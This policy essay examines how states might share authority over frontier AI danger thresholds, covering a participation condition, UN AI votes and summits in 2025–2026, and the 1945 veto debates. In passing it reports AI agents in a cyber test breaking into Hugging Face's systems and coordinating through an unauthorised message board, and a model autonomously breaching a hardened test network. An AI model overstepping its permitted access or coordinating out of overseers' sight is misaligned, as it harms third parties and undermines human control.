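# Sharing authority over AI danger thresholds without losing the states that build frontier AI

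## The problem of binding the states that build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them, while people in every country use them or live with the consequences. Governments have discussed the dangers at a series of summits since 2023 and at the United Nations, but the resulting commitments are mostly soft law, meaning promises without legal force. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that only a few states take a steady part in the most important of these efforts. Many other states now want a say in deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. A binding decision would have to bind the states where the companies are, and those states can refuse to take part.

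### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a description, written in advance, of something an AI model can do that triggers a duty, a limit or a ban. Companies already write their own. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has one for cyberattacks that it calls "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines two ways to meet this threshold. A model meets it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

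On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this description. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It then judged the safeguards good enough for release.

Outside evidence followed in December from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The network's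 builders had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations on whether a model is safe to deploy. A committee of its board oversees those decisions, and no government has a vote on them.

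States that wanted to set such a line together would have to agree on the capability, who runs the test, how strong the evidence must be, what happens when a model crosses the line, and what majority can move the line later. An international arrangement that settles these questions is a threshold regime. Its details affect which models it covers and when. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and a few weeks later it concluded that the model had reached that level. A treaty that applied as soon as nobody could rule the capability out would have covered Astra earlier than one that waited for a firm finding. A limit on what a model can do with its safeguards off would cover Astra, while a limit on what an ordinary customer can get out of it might not.

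### Who builds and who does not

Developer states are those whose companies or laboratories build frontier AI, currently mainly the United States and China. All other states are non-developer states, whether rich like Norway or poor like Niger. China is a developer state, though it considers itself a developing country.

The line between states that build frontier AI and states that don't is a little blurred. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke lists the European Union with the United States and China as a first mover in both AI systems and the rules for them, although the EU's influence rests more on its rules than on its models. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also describes governments in Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta as competing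 for influence over how AI is governed across borders. States that don't build frontier AI therefore need not vote together. A rich one may have its own testing institute and a chip industry to protect, while a poor one may care more about getting access to the models at all.

### Why other states want binding authority, and why it may be worthless

The argument for binding authority starts with harm that crosses borders. Someone in one country could use a model built in another to shut down a hospital in a third, whose government had no part in deciding that the model was safe to release. People exposed to a serious risk normally have some claim to be asked first. Oweke makes a related argument about the UN, the only forum open to every country. Many governments have found unfair international rules on tax and debt painful to correct, and they want to avoid depending on AI technology and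 rules that they did not help to make.

That argument supports including everyone, but the case for binding votes also depends on incentives. A developer state deciding whether to allow a release weighs the gains at home against the harm at home, and it counts harm abroad only as far as its government cares about foreigners or fears their reaction. A vote that can go against the developer state changes this calculation in a way that listening to other states does not.

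The consent argument also has weaknesses. If every exposed state had to agree, any one of them could block any model. If a majority decided instead, the outvoted states would not have consented. The argument therefore supports giving exposed states a share in the decision better than it supports giving each one a veto. Blocking a release can also hurt people abroad, since a model that finds security flaws can help people fix them.

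Opponents of binding authority can accept that all this is fair and still object that a rule the builders reject binds none of the states that matter. The economist Scott Barrett studied the same difficulty in treaties on the climate and the ozone layer. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the facts that nobody can force a country to join and that members can withdraw. All countries gain if all cooperate, but each gains more if the others cooperate and it does not. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay, given what the others will do. In this kind of model, a self-enforcing treaty can hold some two hundred countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small, and for some problems it cannot hold even three.

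An agreement on frontier AI depends on fewer states than a climate treaty does, which should help, but it depends more on each of them. A country that stays out of a climate treaty leaves roughly its own emissions uncovered. If both developer states stayed out of a threshold regime, it would bind only states that cannot build the systems it restricts. The members would also lose evidence, because testers generally need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model with its safeguards off.

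This problem may get worse over time. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models climate agreements as a game in which countries keep emitting and investing in green technology over the years, so their positions keep changing. States that build frontier AI likewise keep developing it during negotiations, and a state that pulls ahead may need the agreement less by the end.

States that do not build frontier AI still have some leverage over those that do, so "nobody who matters" is too strong. They buy AI services and host data centres, and frontier developers depend on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. They cannot make a developer state join, but they can affect how much it loses by staying out.

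### Exit and voice

The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation they belong to getting worse can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought that the easier it is to leave, the less people bother to argue. Loyalty or a heavy penalty for leaving keeps them arguing. In one of his examples, a publicly funded school declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have pressed it hardest to improve.

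A threshold regime could lose its members in the same order, starting with the developer states, which know most about the models and can leave most easily. A non-developer state can leave too, but its hospitals would still be exposed to attack. In practice it has only voice, meaning a right to be heard, to advise, or to cast a vote that cannot block a decision alone.

Critics of the book replied that people can use exit and voice together, and Hirschman came to agree. In 1993 he wrote about East Germany, where the flight of some citizens in 1989 had led others who wanted to stay to protest. Between states, this combination is probably more important than the trade-off between exit and voice. Other governments pay close attention to a developer state's complaints because it might leave. For states, exit also has to include refusing to join, since no government belongs to a treaty by default.

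### The participation condition

A short inequality captures the developer state's choice. It joins if

**benefit − (chance of losing a vote × loss from losing it) ≥ outside option**

The benefit is everything the state gains from the regime, such as limits on its rival's models and early warning of dangerous test results elsewhere. The chance is the probability that the other members outvote it on something it cares about. The loss is the harm it suffers from being outvoted, such as having to shelve a finished model. The outside option is what the state can expect if it stays out, including any restraint that the members show anyway.

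If membership brings a benefit of 10 and a 0.2 chance of a loss of 30, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so membership is worth 10 − 6 = 4. A state with an outside option worth 6 stays out, even though it likes the regime and expects to avoid the loss four times out of five.

Turning the inequality around gives the highest chance of defeat that the state will accept:

**(benefit − outside option) ÷ loss = (10 − 6) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.13**

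This is roughly one chance in eight, and it measures how much binding authority the other states can hold before this builder refuses to join. It falls quickly as the potential loss grows, reaching 0.04 when the loss is 100 instead of 30. If the outside option is worth more than 10, no voting rule will persuade the state to join.

The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. The condition also treats a government as a single actor with stable views, when an election can suddenly change its view of every term. A government that dreads one catastrophic defeat will be more cautious than the averages suggest. The condition can still help analyze a real negotiation by asking which of the four quantities a concession changed.

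### Four ways to bring the state in

The other states can work on any of those quantities. Each row below starts again from the example above.

| Change | Value of membership | Outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for the developer state | 10 − (0 × 30) = 10 | 6 | Joins |
| Smaller mandate: benefit 9, loss 15 | 9 − (0.2 × 15) = 6 | 6 | Just joins |
| Side payment worth 2 | 10 + 2 − 6 = 6 | 6 | Just joins |
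| Penalty of 2 on outsiders | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 | Just joins |

A veto is the power to stop a decision that others support. Giving one to a developer state deprives the other states of authority in exactly the disputes for which they wanted it, even though it looks like the surest way to get that state to join. A second developer state is unlikely to accept less, so it would want a veto too. Once this rival can block limits on its own models, every state benefits less from belonging. If the benefit falls from 10 to 5, the first state stays out even if it is offered a veto.

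With a smaller mandate, the other states keep their votes but have less to vote on. They might rule on the release of models but not on training or testing, which would miss part of the danger. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model as a risk during internal development as well as after release. In 2026, AI agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. A regime confined to releases would not have covered the break-in.

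A side payment could be access to markets or a concession in another negotiation, since money would make little sense as an offer to the two largest economies in the world. The other states have to provide it without knowing how large it needs to be, because only the developer state knows what its outside option is worth, and it has every reason to exaggerate that value.

A threatened penalty harms the other states mainly when it fails and they have to carry it out, whereas they owe a side payment when it works. A country whose businesses run on American models would hurt itself by shutting them out, and the developer state can retaliate. The developer state knows this, so it may not believe the threat.

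Three subtler devices leave the other states with more authority. One is to raise the majority needed for a decision, which lowers the developer state's chance of defeat from 0.2 to 0.13 but makes decisions harder to reach.

They can also make withdrawal easy. If the state can leave after a lost vote at a loss of only 15, it never has to bear the loss of 30, and membership is worth 10 − (0.2 × 15) = 7, enough for it to join. Easy withdrawal is one reason Western governments accepted one vote per country in the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement. But the state will then obey a decision only while obeying harms it less than leaving would.

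The last device is an entry-into-force condition, which lists the ratifications required before a treaty binds anyone. Suppose the outside option of 6 comes entirely from the rival's restraint, which the outsider enjoys without accepting any limits itself. If the treaty binds neither developer state until both have ratified, a state that stays out leaves its rival unrestrained too. The outside option then falls to zero, so membership worth 4 becomes attractive. But either state can also keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

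### What refusal looks like

A developer state that expects from the start to lose more than it gains from a treaty can decline to join. A possessor boycott occurs when the states that hold a technology jointly refuse to negotiate or join a treaty restricting it. The clearest example is the nuclear-armed states' absence from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

A state may also join and later leave. Leaving may have become more attractive as its companies pulled ahead, or new members may have made it more likely to be outvoted. It may also leave for reasons that have little to do with any vote, such as a change of government.

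A state that finds membership useful but dislikes where the regime is going has reason to stay and obstruct it from inside. It can withhold its contributions or block consensus on one procedural point after another. In a threshold regime, it could also let its companies stop giving testers the kind of access that AISI needed for the Zero Energy runs, leaving the other members to vote on models they could not examine.

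An exemption is the easiest form of refusal to miss. The rule passes and the developer state remains a member in good standing, so a count of ratifications would show full membership even though the rule does not apply to that state's companies.

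## The United Nations AI votes and summits of 2025 and 2026

Most non-developer states have pressed for a say over AI at the United Nations, where each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. By the end of 2026 they had obtained two new bodies, one to study AI and one to discuss it, neither of which can bind a government. The Assembly itself decides on the UN's budget and appointments, but otherwise it can only make recommendations. The United States objected to the new bodies even though, in the terms of the participation condition, it faced no chance of losing a binding vote.

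AI was a minor subject at the UN until recently. Only five delegations mentioned it in the General Assembly's general debate in 2022. In the September 2026 debate, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke mentioned it, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

### What the panel and the Dialogue can do

UN members agreed in principle to create both bodies in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025. The European Union's representative was pleased by the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries,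 stressed that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations without giving up its priorities. The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution, but at the same meeting it requested one on a routine text about the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against that text.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the body that studies AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can have at most four of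 the 40 seats between them.

The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publishes one summary report a year, with optional shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives the panel no power to test a model, demand documents from a company or tell a government what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. If a company announced that a model had reached a dangerous level of skill, as OpenAI did with Astra, the panel could explain to governments what that meant, but it could not check the claim without the company's help, and its finding would not require anyone to act.

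Publishing still gives the panel some influence. In September 2026, as the Assembly opened, the panel issued a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This gave governments without their own testing institutes an account of the incident from a source other than the company responsible for it.

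The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. In 2027 they must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI internationally. Neither body has a new budget, so both depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. In the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue them.

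The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

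The panel presented its first report at the same meeting. By its count, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

### Why the United States objected to bodies without power

A month after the resolution passed, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. He spoke one day before the Dialogue's launch meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

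CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this position to the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025, before the resolution. According to the plan, many international efforts to govern AI favour burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and China has growing influence over those efforts. The administration preferred to set standards by exporting American technology. If other countries use American chips and models, American practice can become the norm without negotiation.

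In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 panel members came before the Assembly the next month, the American representative this time asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

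The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about Russia's nominee because of that expert's links to a large state-owned bank and other Russian institutions. The other 72 members did not vote, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the American position was than of how many governments cared about the panel.

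Kratsios repeated the rejection on February 20 at an AI summit in New Delhi. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from new competitors and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He also complained that the UN's Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

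The charge of "overreach" makes more sense as an objection to what the panel might lead to than to the panel itself, which may only summarise research. Kratsios came close to saying this in September 2026, when he told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The resolution still leaves room for the UN's role to grow. Governments would negotiate the text of the "common understandings" of 2027, which they do not do for the panel's reports. The Assembly could also widen the mandate of either body when it reviews them, and the February vote suggests that the United States would have trouble preventing this. Even without a wider mandate, the panel could affect American companies. If its 40 scientists described a dangerous cyber capability precisely enough, regulators elsewhere could copy the description into law without any American official having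 voted on it.

On the other hand, objecting took little effort. A government that saw the panel as a serious threat would probably have fought harder in August 2025, while the terms were still open. The United States also sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. General hostility to the UN may explain the February vote just as well as worry about AI rules does.

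Which explanation is right matters because a government that fears drift might accept a narrow treaty that members could expand only with its consent, while no voting rule would win over a government that dislikes international bodies as such. American officials have given both kinds of reason, and the UN votes don't show which is right.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on September 21, 2026, is the closest a group of governments has come to asking for a threshold regime. Its 22 first signatories were Finland's president and prime minister, the president of the European Commission, and one signatory from each of 19 other countries. Eleven of the 20 countries are clearly European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia,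 Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution", which would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

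The power to convene states is only the power to call a meeting, which is much less than binding authority. The signatories did not specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, what the assembled governments could then do, or what majority they would need. If the institution had existed when OpenAI announced that Astra met its Critical threshold, governments might have met to discuss it within days, but OpenAI and the United States would still have decided whether the release went ahead. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures, but the Call does not contain the word "binding".

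The modest wording may have been an attempt to make it easier for the developer states to sign. If so, it did not work at the launch, where neither the United States nor China signed, although the Call remains open to others.

Their absence alone would not prove much, because France, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Japan were not among the first signatories either, and some of these governments want international rules. Two days later, France's foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN. The United Kingdom plans to pursue a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The American president, however, explained his country's refusal himself the day after it happened.

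### The American refusal and the companies' requests

President Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to have the Department of Justice watch the technology and to lead the world in it responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He added that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

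On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Kratsios as telling the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

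Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of two American AI companies asked for more international cooperation at the same meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

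A developer state and its developers can therefore want different things. This could help the other states, since a company that favours common tests might give evaluators access even if its government stays out of a treaty. But neither Altman's nor Amodei's list included a right for other governments to vote on a release, and the American government can punish a company that defies it. Roytburg reports that Trump, in a post rejecting the warnings of AI executives, stressed his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei.

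Russia, which has a veto in the Council but is not a frontier developer, took a third position. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls on AI, and any dialogue to take place between governments and proceed by consensus. A consensus rule would give every participant a veto, including the developer states.

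### What the other states asked for

Non-developer states want more influence, but they disagree about what to use it for. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from that September week. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. President Erdoğan of Türkiye made the strongest legal demand, calling for a UN convention on AI.

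South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules, and he connected this with the continent's critical minerals and the wish to process more of them at home. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a major source of cobalt, made a similar connection. Both governments were hinting that their minerals gave them leverage, although withholding them would reduce their own countries' income.

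Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took a middle position. He said that his government took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a small number of countries or companies would use safety to control who gets the technology. A threshold regime could easily have that effect, for example by keeping a powerful model from general release while letting trusted customers in a few rich countries use it. Pakistan would then bear part of the risk and get none of the benefit.

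Nigeria and India showed less support for a global limit. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but gave equal emphasis to its use in health care, farming and education. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities. A country that hopes to build frontier AI one day has reason to distrust a treaty that restricts newcomers. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected preemptive regulation altogether.

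The disagreement matters for the voting rules of a threshold regime. Judging by these statements, non-developer states would not vote as a bloc to stop dangerous models, which makes a developer state less likely to be outvoted. Nigeria or Argentina might vote with the United States to allow a release, while Türkiye or Barbados might vote to stop it. On access, though, a developer state might be nearly alone. A rule that let a majority demand cheap access to models or computing power could frighten it more than a rule about danger.

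Speeches are weak evidence of how governments would vote, of course. They cost nothing, and a domestic audience is often the one that counts.

### The Bridgetown summit and the divided vote of November

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on November 23, where Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Its elements include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026). Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ended in December, so a successor would have to keep pressing governments to act.

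The summit's formal result, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

Mottley made the summit's most concrete suggestion about authority. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it should be a condition of the sale. Barbados would hold this power as a customer, so it would need only a supplier willing to sell on those terms, not a treaty or a majority. Small countries could strengthen their position by negotiating together. But the switch would protect Barbados only against failures of the models it had bought, and someone abroad could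 still use a different copy to attack a Barbadian bank.

In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a tougher use of buying power, requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Such a condition would penalize outsiders, and the penalty would be greater if the whole European Union imposed it than if a small market such as Barbados did.

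Later that week the Assembly's Second Committee, in which all members discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Its contents look harmless. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes it as supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The draft also affirmed the UN's role in discussing the use of AI for development, and left out military uses.

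EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the objections to the draft. The American delegation thought it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The British delegation pointed to the lack of consensus. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay voted against the draft as well.

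Russia's representative denied that the draft duplicated anything. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) quotes the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, who accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which probably made European governments less likely to support it.

The opponents included strong supporters of international AI governance. Norway had helped to launch the Call for Control two months earlier, and the leaders of Ireland, Canada and Australia had signed it. Most of the 57 votes therefore cannot count as votes against a UN role in AI. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, in New York in May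 2027. When a forum has no budget, a state can have the right to speak there but be unable to pay for delegates.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, which relied on the UN's press release, gives 47, while Kommersant gives 42. The higher figure fits better with attendance because it brings the total to 183 states. EconoTimes reports that 183 and 184 states took part in two other votes at the same session. Kommersant expected the full Assembly to take up the draft in December. No report of a plenary vote had appeared by December 5.

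The United States lost both votes in 2026, but by very different margins. In February, only one other state joined it in opposing the panel's appointment, which 117 states supported. The appointment would have passed under almost any rule short of unanimity. In November, 56 other states joined it in opposing the draft, which won 58% of the votes cast for or against and would have failed under a two-thirds rule. A developer state would therefore learn little about its chance of defeat in a threshold regime from the number of non-developer members. It would need to know who writes the proposals and whether its usual partners object to them.

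### China's position and the routes outside the UN

China sounds much more favourable to the UN than the United States does. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's call for shared global governance with the American rejection of it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave development and security equal weight.

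These statements have required China to give up little so far. A body that cannot prescribe anything cannot impose rules on Chinese companies, and emphasising capacity-building wins China support from governments that consider it the top priority. China also did not join the Call for Control, the one text that mentioned capability thresholds. Its behaviour at the UN does not show whether it would accept limits if the United States did too, or is praising the UN because American opposition makes limits unlikely.

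China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it, as Tanner and colleagues report. It will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which falls well short of a regime that could stop a model's release. It may offer poorer countries technology sooner than the UN can, but members that want limits on Chinese models would have to seek them in an organisation that China founded and hosts.

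The United States made a rival offer in June 2026, when it signed a joint statement with 34 other countries on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". They signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union joined Pax Silica at that summit, and their leaders signed the Call for Control three months later. They evidently saw no need to choose between a supply chain with the United States and an institution that the United States opposes. Their place in the supply chain could give them some influence over American policy, but it also gives them something to lose in a dispute with the United States.

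The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal and suggests that the UN's processes might eventually connect with it.

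The channel could benefit every state by reducing the danger of a misunderstanding between the United States and China, the two countries where an accident is most likely to start. But it could also hurt the other states, because early warning from a rival is one of the main benefits that a threshold regime could offer a developer state. If the United States and China can get that warning from each other, each has less to gain by joining a regime in which others vote.

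Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026), so other governments have no text to hold either side to.

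## The Security Council veto and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1946

Article 25 of the United Nations Charter obliges all members to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a permanent seat and a veto, so both developer states can already block the Council. Smaller states fought this arrangement for weeks in 1945 and lost. A year later, the United States proposed an exception to the veto for the atomic bomb, which it alone possessed.

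### How the great powers settled on a veto

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave nearly every member a veto, since most decisions needed the agreement of all members present. It had 58 members at its peak, but the United States stayed out even though it would have had a veto. James (2024) explains in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that opponents in the Senate objected to Article X of the League's founding treaty, which committed members to protect each other's territory. They feared that this would draw the country into wars however its delegates voted. A veto protects a state from later decisions but not from obligations already in the treaty, and this difficulty came up again in 1946.

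James finds that the leaders of all four powers planning the United Nations (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) wanted a veto in nearly all cases, contrary to the common story that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. They disagreed about whether a great power should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. The Americans and British could accept this rule because they expected to have many friends on the Council, while the Soviet Union expected none and refused. Even Roosevelt worried in January 1945 that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico without an American vote.

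At Yalta the next month, the three main Allied leaders agreed on a compromise. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully, but a great power could still veto sanctions or force, even against itself.

### What the smaller states wanted and what they got

About fifty delegations met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter. Many smaller states thought the veto contradicted the "sovereign equality" the great powers had promised them during the war. Their best-known spokesman was H.V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister. According to Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, Evatt accepted a veto over enforcement because nobody could force a great power to fight, but he objected to letting one country block mediation or an amendment to the Charter. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he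 told the press.

Evatt suggested that it should take three vetoes to defeat a motion. He also wanted amendments to pass with the agreement of three of the five permanent members, after two-thirds majorities in two successive General Assemblies. Both proposals failed. The great powers had written the draft, and Evatt (1945) reminded his government in *Evatt to Chifley* that changing its voting formula required a two-thirds majority. The veto's defenders therefore needed only a third of the votes to keep it.

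They also threatened to leave. In May, at least two of the five big delegations were spreading the word that Russia would not ratify a Charter with a weaker veto, according to Papers Past's *San Francisco Talks*, a press report from the conference. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his copy. President Truman later wrote that the Senate would never have approved the Charter without a veto.

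This was probably true of the veto as a whole, given the Senate's rejection of the League, but not of every veto the great powers asked for. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) reported that on June 1 the Soviet delegation claimed one permanent member could stop the Council from even discussing a dispute. The Americans disagreed, and Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow. Stalin called it insignificant and gave way. The smaller states had helped expose the disagreement by sending the great powers 23 questions about the veto, but they won the point because the United States was on their side.

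They also asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural, and therefore exempt from the veto. The great powers replied that this decision would itself be subject to the veto.

The campaign against the veto weakened after France, which had presented itself as a champion of the smaller states, accepted a permanent seat. In June the responsible committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 abstentions. Finkelstein (1955) concluded that most delegations resented the great powers' special position but accepted it as necessary within limits.

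In return, the smaller states received several rights to be heard. The General Assembly can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. It can also make recommendations, but not on a dispute the Council is handling unless the Council asks. A country involved in a dispute can join the Council's discussion of it but cannot vote. One provision goes further and lets a country outside the Council take part in decisions about using its troops if the Council has asked for them under a standing agreement.

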